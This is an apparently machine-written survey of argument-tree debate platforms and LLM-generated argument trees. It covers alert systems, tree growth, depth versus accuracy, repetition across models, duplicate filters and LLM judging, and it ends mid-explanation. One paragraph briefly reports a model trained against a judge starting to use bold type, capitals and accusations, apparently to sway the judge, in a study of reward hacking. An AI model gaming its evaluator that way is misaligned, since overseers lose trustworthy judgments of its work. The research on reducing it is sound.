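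The claim about online retailers supports the prediction that shops would lose customers, but gives no reason to think the ban would cause the loss. It belongs under that prediction but is irrelevant to what the prediction was meant to show about the ban.

A pro or con label describes only one step, but the formal rule carries its effects up to the thesis. "Online sales fell last year" defeats the claim about online retailers, and so also defeats the worry about shops that the claim supported. The thesis about cars is then justified by a side argument about online retail, although nobody has said anything about how a ban would affect shops.

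Small drifts away from the thesis add up as a branch gets deeper. If nine links in ten preserve the relevance to the thesis, and a branch never recovers once it has drifted, only about 59% of claims at level 5 are still relevant (0.9^5). The nine in ten is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Measuring it would be useful because drift could also partly explain why deep claims get few replies. People who came to discuss cars have little reason to answer a claim about last year's online sales.

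A moderator who checks each claim only against the one above would accept every step in this branch. To catch the problem, someone has to ask whether the online retailers matter to the effect of a ban. On Socratrees, users could have raised this as an argument about the link itself, but it would be simpler to ask moderators to read two claims up instead of one.

### Klein's alerts for neglected parts of a map

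Klein's main answer to neglected branches was software that monitors the map and directs people to where they are needed. He called this attention mediation. *DCLA Meet CIDA* (Buckingham Shum, De Liddo and Klein, 2014) describes how it works on the Deliberatorium.

The method starts from a list of what a good debate should achieve, such as finding all the important arguments for and against each answer. For each goal, the designers list what could go wrong and how software might detect it. By 2014, this model of goals, problems and detection methods had nearly 300 components. Small programs continuously scan the map for signs of trouble, and each scores how strong the signs are. When a score is high, the system notifies users who seem able to help.

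| What may be wrong or finished | What the software looks for | Who should get the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments are missing | Answers with few or no arguments, or with ratings that their arguments don't explain | Authors |
| A topic is mature | Deep branches, stable ratings and little new activity | The "customer" who wants the result, such as the city council |
| Groupthink | One answer gets most of the views, ratings, edits and additions | The topic manager, who is responsible for the debate's progress |
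| Balkanisation | Users form clusters and ignore the other clusters' ideas | The topic manager |

The test for missing arguments combines two signals. The first is that an answer has few arguments. The second is a gap of more than 2 points between the answer's average rating and the rating the software predicts from people's ratings of the arguments. If "Ban private cars" has a predicted rating of 2.1 out of 5 and an actual average of 4.5, the gap is 2.4, which is enough to trigger the alert. Residents presumably have reasons for liking the ban that nobody has written down yet, perhaps quieter streets.

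*Metrics for Large-Scale Deliberation* (Klein, 2014) proposed using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to detect possible groupthink. If four answers to the traffic question have received 40, 4, 3 and 3 contributions, the coefficient is 0.56. It would be 0 if the contributions were spread equally and 0.75 if one answer had received them all. A high value doesn't prove groupthink, since one answer may simply be better, but a manager can use it to see where the alternatives have had little scrutiny.

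Buckingham Shum and colleagues had some evidence that organisers wanted this kind of help. They held workshops with five organisations that run online debates, with about ten participants in each. About 70% of those consulted considered shallow contributions and patchy coverage an important or very important problem.

### Would the alerts reach a deep leaf?

The alert for answers with few arguments works best near the top of a map. If it applied to every claim, it would fire far too often, because at least half of Kialo's claims have no replies. A tree of 2,000 claims would produce at least 1,000 alerts.

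Replying to a leaf wouldn't reduce the number of leaves, because the reply becomes a new leaf. If somebody replies to a claim that already has an answer, the number goes up by one. A platform that flags leaves therefore needs a way for readers to record that they have checked a claim and have nothing to add, since a reply would only replace one alert with another.

Under the maturity measure, an abandoned branch could also look finished. Buckingham Shum and colleagues expect a debate to move from new posts to refinements and then to relative quiet. But a branch is also quiet if people never found it. View counts would help distinguish the two cases, and the Deliberatorium's groupthink measure already uses them.

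How the system chooses whom to alert may be a bigger problem. It infers a user's interests from the posts they have already put effort into and the neighbours of those posts. It then prioritises posts that have high or growing activity, have ratings that differ strongly from the user's own, or are becoming controversial. A neglected claim at level 7 has little activity and few ratings, so it would rarely qualify. Matching alerts to interests makes people more likely to respond, but it could also send them back to branches they already know.

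False alarms are another problem, which Buckingham Shum and colleagues call an open challenge. They suggest letting users confirm or reject each alert, so the system can focus on those that many people confirm. That should work for busy topics, but it relies on several people seeing the same alert, and deep branches get few visitors.

### Did the alerts move anyone?

Researchers tested displays based on these ideas in CATALYST, an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2015. Its debating site, DebateHub, had a dashboard meant to show newcomers where the debate stood and how they could best contribute (Arniani, Cottica and colleagues, 2015, *Harnessing the Power of Collective Intelligence*). The project ran a field experiment and a laboratory study of ten displays, including one that showed how contributions nested under each other (Ullmann, De Liddo and Bachler, 2014, *Collective Intelligence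 Analytics Dashboard Usability Evaluation*). Both studies examined whether the displays were useful and easy to use.

In the early results, users found abstract signals hard to interpret, according to *Project Testbed* (Parent, De Liddo and colleagues, 2015). This is plausible, since a volunteer can't work out what to write from a Gini coefficient of 0.56. The team added measures it hoped would be more directly useful, improved how it presented the existing ones, and evaluated them in a smaller conversation and in experimental settings.

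None of this shows that alerts moved effort to neglected branches. People can like a dashboard and keep replying where they always did, and a confusing alert might still prompt a reply if it links directly to the right claim. No trial seems to have measured the change in replies, although the University of Naples also tested DebateHub with the dashboard, according to CATALYST.

A fairly simple trial could test this directly. A platform could take 400 unanswered claims of similar age and level, send alerts about a random half, and compare views, votes and replies between the halves after a month. It should also check whether replies elsewhere in the tree fell, because the alerts might only draw effort away from other claims. That shift could still be worthwhile if the effort went to the claims the verdict depends on.

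## How fast generated trees outgrow their readers

People leave deep branches unfinished, but a program can answer every claim in a tree. In the usual method, the program asks a language model for b pros and b cons of the thesis, repeats the request for each new claim, and stops at depth d.

With the car ban as the thesis and b = 2, the first round produces two reasons for the ban and two against it. The second round adds two pros and two cons to each of those four claims, which makes 16 more, and the third adds 64. Each level is 2b times as large as the one above, so a full tree contains

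N = 1 + 2b + (2b)² + … + (2b)^d = ((2b)^(d+1) − 1) / (2b − 1)

claims, counting the thesis. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *ART*, a paper on a system that checks factual statements by generating arguments on both sides.

| Pros and cons per claim (b of each) | Depth (d) | Claims | Reading time at 20 seconds each | Moderating time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
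| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | 85 | 28 minutes | 7 hours |
| 3 | 5 | 9,331 | 52 hours | 778 hours |
| 3 | 7 | 335,923 | 1,866 hours | 27,994 hours |

Both speeds are assumptions. Five seconds a claim may be enough to spot a duplicate, but a reader who wants to weigh each argument needs longer. Even at these speeds, the third tree would take more than a working week to read and over 19 weeks to moderate. The largest Kialo debate in the crawl by Thieyre and colleagues had 3,539 claims, less than half as many as the third tree. The fourth tree is nearly as large as all 2,959 public debates in that crawl combined.

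The program can write the third tree much faster than anyone can read it. ART handles all the claims at one level in parallel, so five rounds of prompts would be enough. Many of the claims would probably repeat each other, since *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that separately generated essays return to the same arguments.

### A tree that is full to the edges

A generated tree has a different shape from a Kialo debate. On Kialo, at least half of the claims have no replies, while one has 152. In a full generated tree, every claim above the last level has exactly 2b replies, and claims on the last level have none. With b = 3, the last level holds five-sixths of the tree. Stopping one level earlier would cut the tree from 9,331 claims to 1,555, and reading those would take less than nine hours.

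The program also adds arguments to branches that people would have left alone. Even a passenger count that settles a question would get three pros and three cons, and each of those would get six replies. But ART's prompt lets the model return "N/A" when it has no convincing argument, so the formula gives the tree's maximum size.

Filling every branch also makes the formal rule useless. All the claims on the last level are justified by default, so each claim one level up has a justified con and fails. Each claim at the higher levels then has a failed pro and fails too, so the thesis fails whatever the model wrote. Getting a meaningful verdict from a full tree requires weighing the arguments, for example by giving each one a strength between 0 and 1.

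### Ways to stop the growth

The simplest limit is a low cap on depth. In ArgLLM, a method Freedman and colleagues published in 2025, a language model writes pros and cons and rates each one, and a formula combines the ratings into a verdict on the thesis. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version that limits trees to a depth of one or two "to avoid overloading the users". *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses only trees of depth one but allows any number of pros and cons.

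ART also stops at depth two, which Wadhwa and colleagues present as a balance between depth of reasoning and the amount of computation. A judge model compares every pro under a claim with every con and picks the stronger of each pair. That makes b² comparisons for each claim with replies, or 13,995 for the tree of 9,331 claims. Wadhwa and colleagues also describe, but don't test, an option to prune a subtree if confidence in its comparisons is low. Pruning happens at the verdict stage, after the model has written the arguments, so it could save readers some time but wouldn't reduce the computation used to write them.

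In *Tree-of-Debate* (2025), Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues let a moderator, itself a language model, decide where to continue. Their system compares two scientific papers by having a model argue for each one. Every node covers a topic, such as how flexible the two methods are, and each side presents its case, responds to the other and revises. The moderator then answers three questions:

- Have the arguments developed enough to justify more debate?
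- Are there important questions that nobody has answered?
- Has one side clearly won?

A yes to either of the first two questions, or a no to the third, opens a new level with three subtopics. Because any one of these answers is enough, the rule tends to add debates, and a maximum depth of three limits the growth. A tree that always expanded would contain 39 debates below the root, each with six turns.

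*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) uses a stricter test for expanding a tree. The system looks for weaknesses that a scientific paper's authors did not mention. Five "skeptics" each examine scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness. A skeptic raises a concern, a model playing the authors responds, and the skeptic revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator may then add up to two concerns that are more specific, if at least two of three conditions hold: there is a deeper issue, the evidence supports a narrower point, and the result would add new information instead of rephrasing the concern. Expansion always stops at depth one.

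A program can also add a fixed number of claims at each level. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) does this with Qnt-Arg, a system that predicts a debate's outcome from its transcript. The model first writes one argument from each speaker's perspective. At each further level, it adds one pro and one con for each speaker and chooses which existing claims to attach them to. With n speakers and a depth of d, the tree has 1 + (2d − 1) × n claims, so eight speakers and a depth of five give only 73. Some claims get several replies and others none, which is closer to how a crowd-built tree grows.

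*ToE* ("Tree of Evidence"; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks news claims against sources on the web. It scores how likely a claim is to be true and how reliable the evidence for that score is. If reliability is below 0.7, it expands the tree by splitting the claim into two to four parts, such as who was involved and where it happened, and checks those. Once the evidence is reliable and the answer is clear, it drops any parts it hasn't checked yet. A tree of depth five with four parts at every split would have 1,365 entries, but ToE checks at most 20.

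### What a second level added

Three of these papers compare depth one with depth two. The ART rows below are averages over 15 combinations of model and dataset.

| System | Task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Judging statements true or false | 69.0% correct | 56.3% correct |
| ArgLLM, tested by Wadhwa and colleagues | The same | 64.7% correct | 65.7% correct |
| Qnt-Arg | Predicting debate outcomes | 78.32% correct | 78.41% correct |
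| ArgLLM, tested by Han and colleagues | The same | 65.69% correct | 64.64% correct |
| Tree-of-Concerns | Finding unstated weaknesses in papers | 36.1% coverage, 40.3% precision | 37.4% coverage, 22.1% precision |

ART's result is the most dramatic. Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on medical exam questions, general-knowledge questions and common misconceptions, all in the form of statements, half of them true. Five models from the Llama and Mistral families wrote one pro and one con per claim, and Llama 3.3 70B judged the arguments. The deeper tree did worse than the shallower one in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Its average accuracy was 56%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

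The extra arguments are unlikely to be the cause on their own, because ArgLLM gained a point with trees of the same size. ArgLLM is ART without the comparisons, so the comparisons are the likelier culprit. Both systems combine the strengths of the pros beneath a claim into a single figure S, and those of the cons into A:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The s values are the strengths of the individual pros, and A is calculated the same way from the cons. If the claim's own strength is t, its new strength is t + (1 − t)(S − A) when the pros are stronger and t − t(A − S) when the cons are stronger.

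Suppose the judge model rates every argument at 0.8, and the thesis starts at 0.5. With one pro and one con, ART's single comparison raises the winner to 0.9 and lowers the loser to 0.4. If the pro "The air would be cleaner" beats the con "Shops would lose customers", the thesis rises to 0.75 and ART accepts it.

Adding another level can reverse this result. If the con under clean air beats the pro beside it, clean air falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If the pro under the worry about shops wins, that worry rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With both changes, the thesis drops to about 0.38 and ART rejects it, so two comparisons between minor arguments have reversed the result of the comparison between the main ones. This could easily happen often, because the model has to write something for each side of every claim, and the better-worded argument may win. Wadhwa and colleagues don't test this explanation.

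Wadhwa and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that breadth helps more than depth. Breadth did less harm, but adding a second pro and a second con raised ART's average accuracy only from 69.0% to 69.1%, with improvements in nine of the 15 combinations. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse with a tree, averaging 79.5% when asked directly whether a statement was true and 74.7% with ART at depth one. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, but this still suggests that a strong model may gain little from a tree that it writes itself. Wadhwa and colleagues' main argument for the tree is that people can inspect and contest the reasons for a verdict, which is a good reason to keep it small.

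Han and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a larger test of 2,186 predictions. Adding a second level raised the total number of correct predictions by two. The number rose by five on a Chinese debate dataset, four on US Supreme Court cases and one on Oxford-style debates. It fell by seven on predicting whether an online reply changed the original poster's mind and by one on a debating website, and stayed the same on Wikipedia deletion discussions. None of these changes is large enough to show that depth suits one kind of debate better than another.

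Most of Qnt-Arg's accuracy came from a separate model that supplies a starting score for the outcome. That model alone was right 77.0% of the time. When Han and colleagues replaced its score with a neutral 0.5, the depth-two tree's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

Tree-of-Concerns has the clearest trade-off between finding more weaknesses and having more concerns to read. Its test used 100 papers, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every role. Weaknesses that each paper left unstated were collected from peer reviewers and from later papers that cited the work. Coverage is the share of these weaknesses that appear among the first ten concerns. Adding a second level nearly tripled the number of expansion branches, from 5.2 to 14.8 per paper, but added only 1.3 points of coverage. Tree-of-Concerns reports that the model tended to split concerns that were already specific into narrow or overlapping ones.

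Precision falls partly because of how the test works. Each known weakness can match only one concern, and the test papers averaged fewer than six known weaknesses, so a longer list almost has to score lower. Useful concerns below tenth place wouldn't count towards coverage either. The authors also examined 100 unmatched concerns from the depth-one system and judged only 13 to be wrong. Another 40 were real but more specific than the known weakness, 27 were plausible points that nobody had recorded, and 20 repeated something already admitted in the paper. A researcher who wants every possible objection might therefore accept the longer list, but a busy reviewer probably wouldn't, since an over-specific concern takes as long to read as a good one.

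### Where more depth did help

The first level of expansion in Tree-of-Concerns was much more valuable than the second. The skeptics' opening concerns alone had 14.9% coverage and 21.4% precision. One round of expansion raised these to 34.0% and 34.6% (neither version included the full system's final review). Some of the coverage gain came from having more than five concerns to count, but coverage by the first five alone also rose, to 26.0%.

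One example in the paper concerns DDSP, a method for generating sound. The skeptic first objected that the DDSP paper claimed broad applicability after testing only single instruments and singing. Expansion produced a more useful objection, that the design cannot handle drums or several notes at once. Making a general objection specific improves it much more than dividing it again does.

Depth can also help a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model using verdicts from a judge model and compared three formats: one answer, an answer with a critique, and an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. With a weakened judge, each extra turn improved the trained model's accuracy. Three turns with the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as two turns with the standard judge.

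This kind of depth requires little extra reading, because a rebuttal adds one turn to one branch, while another level multiplies the size of a full tree by 2b. One drawback is that in the third turn, the model began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent, although the judge seemed to focus on the mathematical details.

More turns also stop helping at some point. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) reports a small test on 20 motions, in which a judge model scored each debate after four, six and eight turns. The average was about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the gain from four more was indistinguishable from zero, but the high scores left little room for improvement and the margins of error were wide.

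Two other systems benefit from trees that their audiences never have to read. Tree-of-Debate condenses its tree into a paragraph comparing two papers. Kargupta and colleagues ran it with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B on 100 pairs of papers, and five researchers rated the results. For pairs with the same task but different methods, the summaries scored 93 out of 100 for explaining the similarities and differences, compared with 76 for a single prompt. Merging the subtopics into one debate lowered the score to 68.

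That result supports discussing different topics separately, but it provides little evidence about how many levels to use, since the experiment did not vary the maximum depth. Kargupta and colleagues also noticed that when evidence ran out at deeper levels, the two sides began to propose future studies and new methods. They reasonably see these proposals as possible research ideas, but in a debate about existing papers, the proposals are also a sign that the branch has gone off topic.

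Before a debate, TreeDebater, the debating system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, builds "rehearsal trees" of likely attacks and replies. It reduces a claim's score according to the strongest reply an opponent could make. It looks only as far ahead as the rounds that remain, which is three levels for the opening speech in favour of a motion. More than half of the moves it considered during debates were already in its rehearsal trees.

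With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46% of audience votes shifted towards TreeDebater, compared with 13% for a rival system using the same model. With DeepSeek-V3, the shares were 40% and 30%. The tests covered only four and seven motions, and TreeDebater also revises its speeches using simulated audience feedback, so its advantage can't all be attributed to the trees. The audience only has to listen to the speeches, however large the trees behind them are.

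When people do have to read a tree, extra depth may be most useful for claims whose verdict is uncertain. Qnt-Arg's arguments helped most when the separate model's starting score was close to 0.5. When that model was at least 80% confident, adding the depth-two tree corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

ToE already works roughly this way, since it expands only claims with weak evidence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it beat the best competing method on all four datasets, by 4 to 24 percentage points. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it won on two and lost on two. Wang and colleagues did not compare tree depths. ToE also searched the web, unlike most of its competitors, so its wins may be due more to better evidence than to the shape of the tree.

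## Repetition in arguments written by language models

A bigger tree has more places where the same point can be repeated. People mostly repeat a point because they haven't found the earlier copy, so better search would prevent many of their repeats. Search wouldn't help a model in the same way. When a program prompts the model for cons of "The air would be cleaner", the prompt usually omits what the model has just written under "Shops would lose customers", so the model has no way to avoid repeating it.

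Putting the whole tree into every request would solve that problem, but a model also tends to give similar answers to similar questions. A florist, a bus driver and a wheelchair user bring different experiences to a debate about a car ban, while a thousand requests to one model all draw on the same learned patterns.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 604 compared time to a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, including the river, but 26 of these appeared only when a model listed several metaphors instead of giving one.

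People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so this doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Five models, one argument

*Argument Collapse* makes a better comparison with human writing. Until 2018, the New York Times ran Room for Debate, a series in which invited writers answered the same question in about 350 words each. The researchers sampled 195 of these debates, with 1,039 essays, and added 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. They left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models would be answering them years later.

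Five models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families then wrote essays on the same questions. In the plain version, each request contained only the question. For the Times debates, each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers, and the researchers took one representative main argument per model.

Gemini 3 Flash extracted a main argument and a list of supporting arguments from every essay. A researcher checked 30 of the human essays and found no wrong extractions or important omissions. Gemini then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and gave each pair one of four labels. For example, it might compare "The city should ban cars because the air would be cleaner" with these:

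| Label | The other argument |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | "Cleaner air is reason enough to ban cars" |
| Strong overlap | "Banning cars and buying electric buses would clean the air" |
| Weak overlap | "The city should ban cars because children would be safer" |
| Different | "The city should keep cars because shops depend on them" |

Pairs with either of the top two labels count as a match. To check Gemini's labels, two researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand. They chose the same label for 72% of pairs, and Gemini agreed with one of them on 69% and the other on 63%. On whether a pair matched, the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time, and Gemini agreed with each of them 93% of the time. The exact labels are rough, but the results depend mainly on whether pairs match, and Gemini judged that about as reliably as a person.

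An argument is unique if it matches no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the share of unique arguments to expect in a random sample of m:

U = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the size of the group, d is the number of matches an argument has, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that none of an argument's matches is in the sample with it. If an argument matches two of the nine others in its debate and the sample size is five, that chance is C(7, 4) / C(9, 4) = 35/126, or 28%. The researchers used samples of five, or fewer if a debate had fewer human writers.

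In the Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In Boston Review, the shares were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated arguments for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same position, while others discussed religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

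The models may have seen the older debates in training. But the gap was still large in six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended. In those forums, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments.

The comparison may somewhat overstate how much more varied people's arguments are than models'. An editor who invites five writers to a debate has good reason to choose ones who will disagree, while nobody selects the people who contribute to Kialo. Taking one representative argument per model also hides any variety among that model's essays. Still, neither factor seems likely to explain most of the gap between 65% and 3%.

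### Prompts, personas and mixed models

Asking each model to write a whole set of essays in one request, and to make them as different as possible, greatly reduced repetition. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's own set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, compared with 62% for the human writers in a debate.

Even when a model's arguments differ from one another, they don't necessarily include the ones people make. Each model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments. Together, the five covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of those that several people had made but only 67.8% of those from a single writer. Mixing models therefore helps when each is also asked to vary its answers, but it hardly helps with the plain question, because the models mostly give the same argument.

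About 40% to 52% of the arguments in these varied sets matched nothing a human writer had said. Some could be useful additions, such as the point that Americans are careful about hygiene in private but careless in public. However, the researchers did not judge the quality of these arguments, and the models sometimes made the same argument here too. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models argued that tech workers joining the government were a necessary corrective, which no human writer had argued.

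In an argument tree, the supporting reasons matter as much as the main arguments. The researchers compared people's and models' supporting reasons in 16 debates where both had reached the same main argument. They also tried giving the model a persona made up of a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography.

| Source of the supporting arguments | Unique |
|---|---|
| People | 41.0% |
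| Models given the plain question | 9.1% |
| Models asked to vary their essays | 22.9% |
| One model given different writers' personas | 18.4% |
| Five models given the same writer's persona | 6.8% |

Personas roughly doubled the variety of the models' arguments, but it was still less than half the human level. The models also tended to give general, cautious reasons, while people used specific cases. In the car-ban tree, a model might write "A ban could harm local businesses", while a person might write "Nobody can take a table home on the bus".

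Schaeffer and colleagues had similar results with metaphors on 12 topics. One of their prompts told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of what most models would write and then do something else. With these two prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which is how many equally common ideas would give the same spread, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. More responses were also too hard to classify, so the true change is uncertain.

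The responses looked much more varied when measured with embeddings. One measure of how many independent directions they spread in rose from 44 to 120 with the poet prompt. Anyone who checks a generated tree's variety with embeddings alone could mistake new wording for new arguments.

### How ARGORA filters repeats

Prompts prevent only some of the repetition, so a program can also remove repeats as the tree grows. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Several copies of a language model, each with a different expert role, answer a question, and each answer becomes the thesis of its own tree. The copies write pros and cons at level 1, review each other's claims at level 2 and answer objections at level 3.

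Repeats can distort the verdict on such a tree. By default, ARGORA combines strengths with the same formula as ART and ArgLLM. Suppose the thesis starts at 0.5 and has one pro and one con, each with a strength of 0.5. They cancel out and the thesis stays at 0.5. If the model writes the same pro five times, the combined strength of the pros rises to 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97 and the thesis rises to 0.73, even though the tree contains no new reason.

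Repeats also hide which arguments matter. ARGORA looks for decisive arguments by removing a claim and recalculating the verdict. Removing one of the five copies lowers the thesis's score by less than 0.02, so each copy looks unimportant.

The filter works through the candidates for a new level like this:

1. It measures how similar each candidate's embedding is to those of all the claims one level up, and records the highest score. At level 1, it uses the question, the task and a list of key elements instead.
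2. It drops candidates that score above a threshold. If this would drop all of them, it keeps the one with the lowest score and stops.
3. It sorts the remaining candidates from the lowest score to the highest.
4. It goes down that list and keeps each candidate unless it is too similar to one already kept under the same parent.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and level 1 of the car-ban tree contains "The air would be cleaner" and "Shops would lose customers". The model proposes three claims beneath the one about shops, with these invented scores:

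| Candidate | Highest similarity to level 1 | Similarity to a kept sibling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Retailers would suffer" | 0.86 | Not checked | Dropped |
| "Most customers come on foot or by bus" | 0.55 | None kept yet | Kept |
| "On weekdays most customers come on foot or by bus" | 0.58 | 0.93 | Dropped |

The claim about retailers only restates its parent, so dropping it is right. Only one of the other two can stay, and it is the general claim, because its score of 0.55 puts it ahead of the claim about weekdays, which scored 0.58, in the queue. If the two scores were swapped, the claim about weekdays would stay instead.

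ARGORA's default threshold is a stricter 0.7. Jin and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 198 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4o mini and three experts. Below 0.5, few claims passed the filter. Above 0.5, the number of claims and the running time rose steeply, while accuracy improved modestly. With no filter, the model often failed to finish because the discussion no longer fitted in its memory.

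This is good evidence that a growing discussion needs some limit, but it doesn't show that removing repeats is the best way to limit it. Jin and colleagues did not report how many of the dropped claims were really repeats. Dropping the same number of claims at random would be a useful comparison, since it would also save time and memory.

### Repeats that pass the filter

The filter never compares claims that are on the same level but have different parents. The model could write "Most customers come on foot or by bus" under the worry about shops and again under a worry about restaurants, and both copies would pass if no claim one level up resembled them.

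The filter also misses repeats two levels apart. If "The buses are already full" is at level 1, the filter should drop a copy at level 2, even in another branch, but a copy at level 3 can pass. Each answer's tree has its own filter, so the same point can appear in every tree.

Jin and colleagues merge answers only if their wording is identical, ignoring capitalization. They found that merging similar answers narrowed the discussion that followed, but they give no figures.

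These gaps matter more in larger trees. The full generated tree has 9,331 claims, 7,776 of them on the last level. Those 7,776 claims make about 30 million pairs, of which only 19,440, fewer than one in 1,500, share a parent. Some repeats in distant branches are legitimate, but a linked claim would handle them better than two copies that the program scores separately.

### Deleting the wrong claim

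In the example, the filter dropped the more careful claim, "On weekdays most customers come on foot or by bus", because it shares most of its words with the claim the filter kept. The dropped claim leaves open the possibility that people drive to the shops on Saturdays, which could decide whether the ban should apply at weekends.

*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) points out that similarity methods often confuse similar arguments with similar language. Schaeffer and colleagues give an idea of how often this might happen. They compared pairs of model responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, using two ways of telling ideas apart. Between 54% and 61% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.7, so a filter at that threshold would have treated more than half of them as repeats. Between 20% and 32% were above 0.8.

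ARGORA uses a different embedding model, which may give the same sentences higher or lower scores, so those percentages don't apply directly to it. They are still a good reason to test a threshold on real claims before using it to delete any.

ARGORA's filter also ignores whether siblings are pros or cons, so it could remove a supporting claim because an objection contradicts it in nearly the same words. *Belief Engine* (2026) compares a new argument only with those on the same side. If two are too similar, it keeps the stronger one active and archives the other, so a moderator could still recover it.

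If a program rates the strength of claims, keeping only the highest-rated ones would tend to remove unusual arguments, which models already seldom write. *Argument Collapse* tested six automatic evaluators on debates that had both common and unique arguments. All six preferred essays with common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates. Common arguments may often be better, though, and Kornish and Ulrich's human raters also preferred ideas that resembled many others.

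A language model, rather than a similarity score, could judge the close cases. In *Argument Collapse*, labelling 294,765 pairs of supporting arguments cost about $300, or a tenth of a cent per pair. At that price, checking every pair would cost about $2,000 for a tree of 2,000 claims and about $44,000 for the generated tree of 9,331 claims. It would cost far less to pick out likely repeats with embeddings and have a model judge only those.

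A program that merges claims this way would still need Kornish and Ulrich's rule that every claim in a group must match every other. When the judge labelled A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, it labelled A equivalent to C only 67% of the time.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

Models can also broaden the range of arguments in a discussion between people. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on a chatroom bot, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants in the United Kingdom. Groups of four or five people, randomly assigned to chat with or without the bot, spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

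After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with a prepared list of arguments and picked a missing one at random. The bot, whose label varied between groups, posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered". GPT-4o then counted how many different arguments from the list each person had mentioned. Two researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications in 80% of cases.

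The effects on the number of arguments per person, in standard deviations, were:

| Bot's label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| AI moderator | Not tested | 0.15 |
| Participant | 0.16 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| AI participant | Not tested | 0.06 (not significant) |
| All labels combined | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between bots labelled as AI and unlabelled bots. But the bot that openly took part as an AI participant, rather than as a moderator, had no significant effect of its own. The moderators may have done better partly because the site highlighted their messages in orange.

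In the second experiment, groups without a bot mentioned 15.4 different arguments on average. Groups with an AI moderator mentioned 16.6, and those with a moderator not labelled as AI mentioned 17.4. The bot suggested three arguments per discussion, so the whole increase could have come from people repeating some of its suggestions. Vuk and colleagues think it may also have prompted new ideas, but the two effects can't be distinguished from the counts alone.

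The bot didn't make participation more even. In the second experiment, people in groups with a bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and under three of the four labels they also rated the discussion as less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest the bot may have distracted people because its points didn't always fit what they were discussing. Distraction should be less of a problem in an argument tree, where a program can put a missing argument in the right branch without interrupting anyone.

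Vuk and colleagues built their list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society, so the model only had to identify which ones were missing. A list written by models would probably lack many of the narrower arguments that the models in *Argument Collapse* missed. For the car ban, the city could collect arguments from residents' letters and public meetings, then use a model to check which ones the tree lacks.

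## Letting a model read the whole tree: automated verdicts and summaries

Even with every repeat removed, a generated tree can still be far too long for a person to read, but a language model can get through thousands of claims in minutes. The obvious solution is to have a model read the tree and produce a verdict or a summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends something similar for public debates, where it predicts that models will replace the teams of facilitators who would otherwise read and sort thousands of contributions.

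### Can a model tell which arguments stand up?

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested this on debates that annotators had already turned into graphs by labelling pairs of arguments as support or attack and joining the pairs. The three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men* gave graphs of 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Another 19, averaging 13 arguments, came from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of pros and cons.

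The researchers then deleted every link and put the arguments in a numbered list, in their original order. In the small tree about the car ban, the model would receive four numbered sentences and have to infer that "Most customers come on foot or by bus" answers the worry about shops.

The model had to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. The standard was a ranking by a formula called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which does use the links. Every argument starts with the same weight w, here 0.5, and its replies change it:

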